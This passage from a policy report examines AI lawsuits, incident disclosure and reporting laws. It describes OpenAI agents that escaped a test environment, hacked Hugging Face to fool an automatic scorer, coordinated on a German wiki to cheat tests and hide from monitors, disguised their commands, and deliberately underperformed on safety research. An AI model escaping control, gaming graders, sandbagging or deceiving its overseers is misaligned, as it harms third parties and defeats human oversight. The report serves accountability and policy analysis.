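Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The lawsuits were probably not the main cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), drawing on reporting by 404 Media, says the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of the year and was losing $8–9 million a month.

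Bankruptcy can reveal information that a settlement keeps confidential, because a bankrupt company has to list its creditors, recent lawsuits and many of its recent payments in documents that are public by default. The court can still protect children's names and some confidential material. Any family the company has not yet paid would be a creditor. In mid-October the company had not filed its lists, and the documents Bot Mutiny reviewed did not explain what would happen to the lawsuits. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) directs readers to a website with copies of the court papers.

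The bankruptcy may also scatter the evidence. The company wants to sell nearly everything it owns "free and clear" of claims, and the court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026), the court has ordered an independent ombudsman to review any sale of users' chats and personal data, as the states had urged. But her job is to protect users' privacy, and it is unclear who will keep the old safety tests and staff messages, which contain much less private information than the chats and could be more useful to a regulator.

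State regulators still raised concerns about the product in the company's bankruptcy case after the January settlements. Forty attorneys general filed a notice two days after the company's petition, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). They were concerned that the chatbots had posed as licensed professionals, exposed young users to sexualised and violent conduct, and encouraged children to use illegal drugs and hide content from their parents.

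### How much is hidden

The Character.AI settlements are known to have ended five lawsuits. At least 17 private injury suits against OpenAI, described above, and nine state suits are still open. By this count, there are at least 26 open cases, about five times the number settled.

Character.AI's settlements also do not fit the pattern that worried Galanter, in which a repeat player settles the strong claims and litigates the weak ones. The company apparently settled everything the families' firm had filed. Courts and insurers have almost no outcomes to examine, but at least they do not have a misleading selection of weak cases.

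The known lawsuits don't show how many families settled before suing. A lawyer can send a developer a letter with the chat logs attached, and the developer can pay for the family's silence without a lawsuit. There are 22 known suits, five settled and 17 open. If one claim in three settles before anyone sues, those suits imply 11 hidden claims, and if four in five do, they imply 88. Nobody outside the companies, their insurers and a few law firms has the data to choose between these figures.

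To settle the matter, a researcher would need to know:

- how many injury claims each developer has received, including those that never reached a court, and how many it has paid
- what failure of the product each claimant alleged
- whether the agreements hide only the amount or also the facts, and whether they restrict contact with regulators
- what happened to the internal documents that the claimants' lawyers obtained.

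If experts had the case files, they could repeat Studdert and Mello's malpractice study, rating the strength of settled and litigated claims to see whether developers pay to keep the strong ones from reaching a verdict. They would first have to wait for verdicts, since no injury case against Character.AI or OpenAI seems to have reached one.

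## Which safety findings and incidents AI developers have kept back or disclosed late

A lawsuit requires someone who knows they were harmed and can name the product responsible. Many failures of AI systems never lead to one, because the developer sees them first in its own tests and decides whom to tell and when. The best-documented example is a July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during an internal test. Enough has since become public to reconstruct, almost day by day, who knew what.

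### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an intruder had entered part of its systems earlier that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to a swarm of AI agents, which are models that take actions such as running code in pursuit of a goal. Over a weekend, the agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had told law enforcement and did not know whose model had been used. It thought the attacker might have removed the safeguards from a commercial model or used a freely downloadable one, but the main model involved turned out to be neither.

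On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff investigating the alert on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably responsible, and told the public the next day.

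In that notice, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had escaped the closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face to get the test's answers.

The disclosure was fast if counted from 20 July, but the notice left a lot out and some of it was inaccurate. Fortune (2026) reported that, as of 24 July, neither company had given the exact date of the attack and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about it. The notice did not give the number of agents. It also credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity, although the alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. By then, Hugging Face had stopped the intruders and announced the breach.

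Five weeks later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published better figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make it accept answers they had not earned.

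OpenAI wrote its first notice within a day or so of making the connection, and nothing suggests it meant to mislead. But a regulator who had only that notice would have looked for models that stole exam answers and missed hundreds of agents working together to fool the examiner.

### What OpenAI had noticed since May

OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. OpenAI's report is the main source for what the company had seen before the breach, and much of it is unflattering to the company.

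In May, during training, agents that could not finish their tasks began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store, and other agents replied. By 26 May, some agents had used what they learned there to reach the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the store as a message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the hacking test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, after the shared store crashed, investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI shut it down, made repairs and reported a flaw to the software's maker. It restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents had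 not understood how significant the message board was. The company concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI learned about different parts of the problem at different times. By late May, some staff had seen agents communicating and getting online. The company knew by 5 July that agents had seriously compromised its own systems, and by 20 July that they had probably attacked someone else's. The public heard about the attack within a day of that, but didn't hear about the May activity until OpenAI staff described it at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, about ten weeks after colleagues had first noticed it.

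Earlier disclosure might have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigation found that, from 13 May, agents had been using credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and that on 26 May they used some of these to set up pages on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected to the July breach, but if Hugging Face had been warned then, it would have known to look for such agents about six weeks before the attack.

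The advice of 27 June is close to the internal precedent described in the hidden-record view. Somebody judged that this sort of behaviour did not justify stopping a test, and nobody outside the company could see or question that judgment. It is less clear that anyone relied on it later, which would have to be true for the comparison with precedent to hold. The simpler explanation for July is that people in different parts of OpenAI each knew part of what had happened.

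### The outside investigation and its terms

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what the agents had done. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They agreed with the company on seven questions to study, covering which models were involved, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour.

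The company also set the period, which ran for 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. In practice nearly all the records the investigators read were from 7 July or later. They agreed not to examine:

- whether the breach was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the security compromise went
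- how well OpenAI had investigated the breach and planned to prevent another.

The dates excluded the warning signs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. METR could describe what the agents did but not judge whether the company should have stopped them, which a regulator would probably ask first. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the investigators did a good job but barely touched on "OpenAI's organizational failures".

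OpenAI had some control over what METR published. METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, although METR's confidential report had more than a hundred. It also suggested changes to emphasis and tone, and METR made some of them. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

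METR stated at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but that is better than not knowing whether anything important is missing.

METR makes a more troubling admission in a footnote to the report. It writes that it was conscious, while drafting, that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of its judgment calls, though it stands by its conclusions. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who thinks such groups depend too heavily on staying in a company's "good graces". METR is also a repeat player, because it will want to examine the next incident and only the developer can let it in.

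OpenAI did more to help the investigators than a company that only wanted a favourable report would have done. The original plan was a two-day visit with about 285 agent transcripts. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts. METR describes the staff it dealt with as forthcoming.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use AI to read most of them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had lied.

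OpenAI and METR negotiated these terms for one investigation in the middle of a crisis. Routine tests before a model's release may have looser or stricter ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has also disclosed incidents from its own tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reports that agents took unauthorised actions during these tests, and that one created fake online identities to get into secure systems. Because the institute ran the tests itself, it did not have to ask a developer for the records.

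### Incidents that came out late

*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, 4 September) describes a second message board. Starting in May, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, where they swapped advice on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups. Researchers including the head of Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, found all this in late August by searching the open web.

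Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The company may have known for longer. Nolan writes that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had found the agents and shut them down.

OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and said the case did not belong in that report because it had nothing to do with Hugging Face. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour. That is a fair point about disclosure to the general public, but it does not explain OpenAI's response to Congress. After the July breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked the company whether it knew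 of any similar cases, and according to Ryan, it refused to answer.

The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's rules on the largest AI models, confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German site, but it would not say when the report arrived. The Commission may have known about the site before Reuters did, or it may have learned about it from the Reuters article. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found several more sites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without permission.

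The Australian government waited longer to learn of an incident. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The government learned of this in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public later that month and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). He said that nobody's personal information was believed to be affected at that stage (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) refers to emails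 and texts that reveal delays in Canberra, so officials may have added to the wait.

In a smaller case of the same kind, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". That month Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

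In an earlier case, in June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenes of gun violence. Employees debated whether to alert the police, but the company decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent enough threat. In February 2026 the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police afterwards, and The Wall Street Journal then revealed the employees' debate.

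There are good reasons to set a high reporting threshold, since many people write violent fiction or say things they do not mean, and reporting all of them would expose many innocent users to the police. But the threshold applies to every user, so it works much more like a legal rule than a single incident does. OpenAI wrote that rule and applied it to a difficult case, and people outside the company learned what it had decided only after the shooting.

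| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected knew | When a government body knew | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10–13 July 2026 | 20 July | By 16 July; OpenAI's role on 20 July | By 16 July (law enforcement) | From Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| German website | From May 2026, for about two months | By August | June, when a moderator began deleting pages | By 7 September (European Commission) | From Reuters on 4 September |
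| Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | By September | September | September | From the prime minister in late September |
| Philadelphia police tip | July 2026 | About September | About September | About September (the police) | From Anthropic in October |
| Tumbler Ridge account | Ban in June 2025, attack in February 2026 | June 2025 | February 2026 | After the attack (police) | From The Wall Street Journal in February 2026 |

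The developer was the first to make the matter public in only one of these five cases. That proportion is weak evidence about developers in general, because a case is more likely to attract attention if an outsider exposes it. The delays also had different causes. OpenAI was slow in the Hugging Face case because it did not know what its agents were doing. In the German website case, if Reuters' sources are right, it knew and said nothing, so of the two, a duty to report promptly would have changed only this one.

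### What reaches a system card

Incidents make news, but most safety findings are test results, which developers publish mainly in the system cards of models they release. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so without the breach, the model's test results might never have appeared in a system card. Results for any model that a developer keeps for internal use might also never appear in one.

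Developers also choose which results to report about the models they release, and some of those they publish are unfavourable. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI disclosed that the model's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's had, which makes the model harder to monitor.

The broadest audit of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering a particular kind of disclosure. The average score fell to 40 from 58 the year before, but the researchers had changed many of the indicators, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades nine companies in its AI Safety Index. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped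 Past California's AI Law*, a recent edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain danger thresholds.

Both indexes are useful for comparing companies, but neither can measure what proportion of its safety findings a company publishes. A developer could earn full marks for disclosing an evaluation of hacking ability while leaving ten others unpublished. To find those ten, an auditor would need to compare the card with the developer's internal list of evaluations.

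### Findings that developers volunteered

OpenAI itself disclosed much of the evidence against it. Its staff revealed at Black Hat that the warning signs went back to May, and its August report added the details. Without the company's admission, Hugging Face might have taken far longer to identify its attacker. On 20 July, a day before that admission, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. By 16 October, Fortune reported, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

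OpenAI can reasonably be suspected of releasing the list of 19 to manage a scandal, because it announced a new framework for reporting such incidents only after the Reuters story on the German website, when it could expect outsiders to find more. That suspicion is weaker for *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026. Staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions when it was helping with safety research. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as improving capabilities. OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed this, and an outsider would have struggled to discover it, so a company trying to hide its safety findings would have had strong reason to withhold the paper.

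The companies that publish the most can look the worst. Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting is voluntary, developers that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that do not. In July, by KQED's count, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment. KQED noted that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had no such incidents. Meta had publicised one by early September. The record above is mostly about OpenAI, partly because of how its agents behaved and partly because of how much it and others have published about them.

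Five weeks later, voluntary disclosure had answered many of the questions that Arnold and Llerena listed in July, including how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took, whether there had been earlier signs, and how quickly it told Hugging Face. But Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report left out the instructions the company had given its agents, any code snippets, and the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat three weeks before. Hugging Face's account was shorter but included specific code and evidence from its systems.

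### Estimating what is still missing

A list of published incidents does not show how many incidents there were in total. OpenAI's 19 cases could be 19 out of 20 or 19 out of 200. The dates do not help much either, because if most of the cases are from May and June, the later fixes may have worked, or OpenAI may not yet have found or published the newer ones.

Developers know about some of the incidents missing from their published lists but have not noticed others. An auditor can count the known incidents by comparing the published list with internal alerts, staff messages and incident tickets. Finding the unnoticed ones requires searching the raw records. For a week after the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's leaders did not know that their agents had hacked anyone.

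METR's investigation included a small example of how to measure missing evidence. OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they could have been unrepresentative. For the last visit, it supplied transcripts for every agent that a simple search could link to the message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They could do this because the board was a separate record of the same events. McAlister used much the same method to find the missing appeals court decisions.

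An auditor could apply this to a developer's incidents by taking a random sample of test runs and checking whether any serious misbehaviour in them had reached the incident list. Suppose a proportion *p* of runs contains an unreported incident. The chance of drawing *n* runs and finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If the auditor reads 300 runs and finds no unreported incidents, the rate is probably below 1%. But METR reports that the experiments behind the Hugging Face breach launched tens of thousands of agents, and with 30,000 runs, a rate just under 1% would still allow for nearly 300 unreported incidents. Because serious incidents are rare, an auditor would do better to combine a random sample with a close reading of every run that set off an alert.

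Outsiders without access can attempt a rougher estimate with a method ecologists use to count animals. If two teams search the web separately for traces of rogue agents and find *a* and *b* affected sites, with *m* in common, the total is about *a* × *b* / *m*. For example, if the teams found 20 and 15 sites, with 5 in common, they would estimate a total of 60, of which they had seen 30. The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every site is equally easy to find, but some sites are much harder to find than others. The agents on the German wiki left thousands of public edits, while an intruder in a government portal may leave traces that only the portal's owner can see. The true total would therefore probably be higher than the estimate.

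METR had documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. It also wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with the ability to run the models involved and study the training data. At OpenAI, METR could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the unreleased model that had led the attack. OpenAI had locked that model away after the breach.

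Even full access to the records would not answer every question, because the agents tried to falsify some of them. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised the command it was running. All the examples it found were small experiments and easy to spot. More skilful tampering might leave no sign in the transcript, so an auditor would also need records that the agents could not access.

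## What the law now requires AI developers to report, and to whom

OpenAI volunteered most of what it published about its agents' misbehaviour. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the main duties to report such events come from state laws. Only California's was in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Who California's law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law applies to "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

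A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years. It does not have to publish these summaries for a model it only uses internally.

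Nearly everything in SB 53 depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
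- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. There are four kinds:

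- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them out, and a person is hurt or dies as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to draw out such behaviour.

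Under SB 53, only the deception category can apply when nobody has come to harm. If criminals stole a frontier model's weights and had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to report the theft. Lawmakers limited some categories to incidents that cause harm, among other changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

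The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. On the reporting form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. OpenAI's first notice about Hugging Face, despite its gaps, would probably have been detailed enough to meet these requirements.

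Members of the public can also report incidents through the same online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The agency must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

### Internal use and secrecy

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law does not prescribe how thorough an assessment must be. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty like this can reward a company for testing less, because it then has less to report. Companies must also explain in their published frameworks how they handle risks from internal use, which limits this incentive somewhat.

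The public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports because SB 53 exempts both from the California Public Records Act, under which people can normally request state documents. Instead, Cal OES must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The first is due on 1 January 2027, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists none filed so far. That report may contain very little, since almost any useful detail could identify one of the few frontier developers.

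Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The provision that allows this does not mention the internal-use summaries. The omission is strange because those summaries might contain the first official warning about a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

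In July 2026 Arnold and Llerena examined whether the breach met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which OpenAI would have had to report. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. They thought it was open to argument whether the breach met each part of that category.

They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents had got around restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but perhaps they were just using every available means to finish the task. In July, no public evidence showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's August report showed that agents had occasionally disguised their commands, which strengthens the case for deception.

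The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to test whether the agents would deceive their developer or attack a real company.

The requirement of a materially higher catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena considered the breach far from the mass injury or damage that the law describes. One could reasonably argue that it still meets the requirement, because the law's test is what an incident demonstrates about risk, not how much harm it did, and these agents escaped control and carried out a cyberattack without supervision. But someone would have to show that a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage had become materially more likely.

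Cal OES decided that the breach did not qualify. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He said this 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their findings. An agency spokesperson later said the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

That limit is sensible for something like a stolen employee password, which reveals nothing about how a model behaves, but it is harder to defend here, where a developer's own models broke out and attacked another company. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or how much risk an incident demonstrates, until they have the kind of information a report is supposed to provide.

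Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee on privacy and consumer protection, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The secrecy rules make this hard to check because the public cannot see whether Cal OES has received any reports. If it has received none, that could mean either that no incident has qualified or that companies have ignored the law.

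A lower reporting threshold would have mattered more than a shorter deadline. OpenAI publicly disclosed the breach a day after linking it to its own agents, well within the 15-day limit. But some of its staff had seen warning signs by about 26 May. If the law had required OpenAI to report those signs, a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack.

### Would a chatbot suicide be reportable?

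Sewell Setzer's case is a useful test of SB 53, although he died before the law existed. Character Technologies may not have been a frontier developer, and it was almost certainly too small to count as a large one. The test therefore assumes that the law was in force and applied to the company.

Character Technologies would probably not have had to report the death under SB 53. Nobody had stolen the model's weights, one death is far below the catastrophic threshold, and the chatbot had not deceived its developer. The remaining ground for reporting is loss of control, which SB 53 does not define. The phrase naturally describes a model that its developer cannot stop or correct, and Character Technologies could have changed or switched off the chatbot at any time. A family's lawyer could argue for a broader, less natural reading, in which a chatbot is out of control if it encourages suicide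 against its developer's wishes.

Even a large number of deaths might not meet the catastrophic threshold, because it applies to the harm from a single incident. If 51 people killed themselves after separate conversations with the same faulty model, a developer could argue that these were 51 incidents with one death each.

SB 53 does not require developers to disclose claims, lawsuits or settlements, so the settlement would not be reportable under it. A settlement of the Habib family's suit against OpenAI would not be reportable either.

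Safety tests about self-harm also fall outside the law. In the invented example of 20 lawsuits, the developer had a test showing that its safeguards failed in long conversations. It could leave this test out of its system card and its reports to Cal OES without breaking SB 53, because the required summaries cover only catastrophic risk. For the hidden-record view, this gap is more serious than the one the Hugging Face breach exposed, because the state's main AI reporting law doesn't require developers to report the safety findings most likely to matter in an injury claim.

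California regulates companion chatbots under a separate law, SB 243. From July 2027, the law requires their operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but not to report individual deaths or settlements.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same four categories, so both would treat the breach and the suicide much as California does. They differ mainly in timing, oversight and what officials can share.

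| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting begins | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Probably 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Who receives reports | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
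| Explicit power to share internal-use summaries | No | Yes, with other government bodies | No |
| First annual public summary | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

The New York details come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's reporting requirements have the most room to expand, because the new office can write rules without waiting for the legislature. The act specifically provides for the office to consider requiring more information after an incident, so it could ask for much more than a short statement.

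The start date for incident reporting in Illinois is less clear. Wilson Sonsini (2026) says most of the law's provisions take effect in 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) groups incident reporting with the duties that begin in 2028. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the 2028 date to the framework and the audit but not to incident reports, which supports the 2027 date.

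The audit is Illinois's main addition. Under the earlier text, the auditor can see unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the law, and any other material it reasonably needs. The developer can require the auditor to work on the premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The earlier text requires the auditor to check the framework and the published risk summaries, but puts the duty to report incidents in a different section, so an auditor could approve a company's paperwork without checking whether it had reported every incident.

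Neither New York nor Illinois lets the public request the incident reports. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some states also restrict officials from sharing internal-use assessments, since the federal government is usually better placed to act on a national security risk.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold for harm. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' figure. An incident counts as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a single death or serious harm to one person's health. The definition also covers serious damage to property or the environment, breaches of laws that protect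 fundamental rights, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

A voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the leading Western developers have signed, adds deadlines for a first report:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

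The Hugging Face breach would probably come under the five-day rule. A suicide could come under the ten-day rule, but only if the developer finds a reasonable likelihood that its model caused the death. A company that has just settled a claim without admitting liability has a reason not to make that finding. The duty also may not extend to a death in Florida. The settlement itself would not be reportable in Europe either.

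Europeans cannot read the reports just by asking, because Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain under the Act. The Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report about the German website but would not say when, perhaps partly because of this rule. Article 78(5) allows the Commission and EU countries to share confidential information with foreign regulators under a suitable agreement. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision, which could let an American agency learn from Brussels about an incident at an American company.

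An amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

### Investors and the White House

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have to tell investors about material lawsuits. These companies now include Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 and sold about $81 billion of shares, according to the Associated Press. But the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on legal proceedings generally lets a company leave out a claim for damages worth up to 10% of its current assets (mainly cash and assets it expects to use or turn into cash within a year). The company has to add similar claims together before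 applying the limit.

If Anthropic kept all $81 billion as cash, the limit would be at least $8.1 billion. The $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement would be well below it, and a dozen wrongful-death settlements of $10 million each would total only $120 million. Accounting rules can require a company to disclose smaller losses, and the company must not mislead investors by omission. But these rules protect investors from financial loss, and a dangerous fault that is cheap to settle may never be material to them. The rules do not apply to private companies such as OpenAI.

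The federal government has also obtained voluntary promises. In September 2026 the White House and leading AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards are ready. It is unclear whether the government or the public will see the auditors' findings.

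The accord is unlikely to replace the state reports. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal standard instead of its own incident-reporting rules, but only if that standard is at least as strict. A promise to hire auditors would not meet that test.

### Enforcement so far

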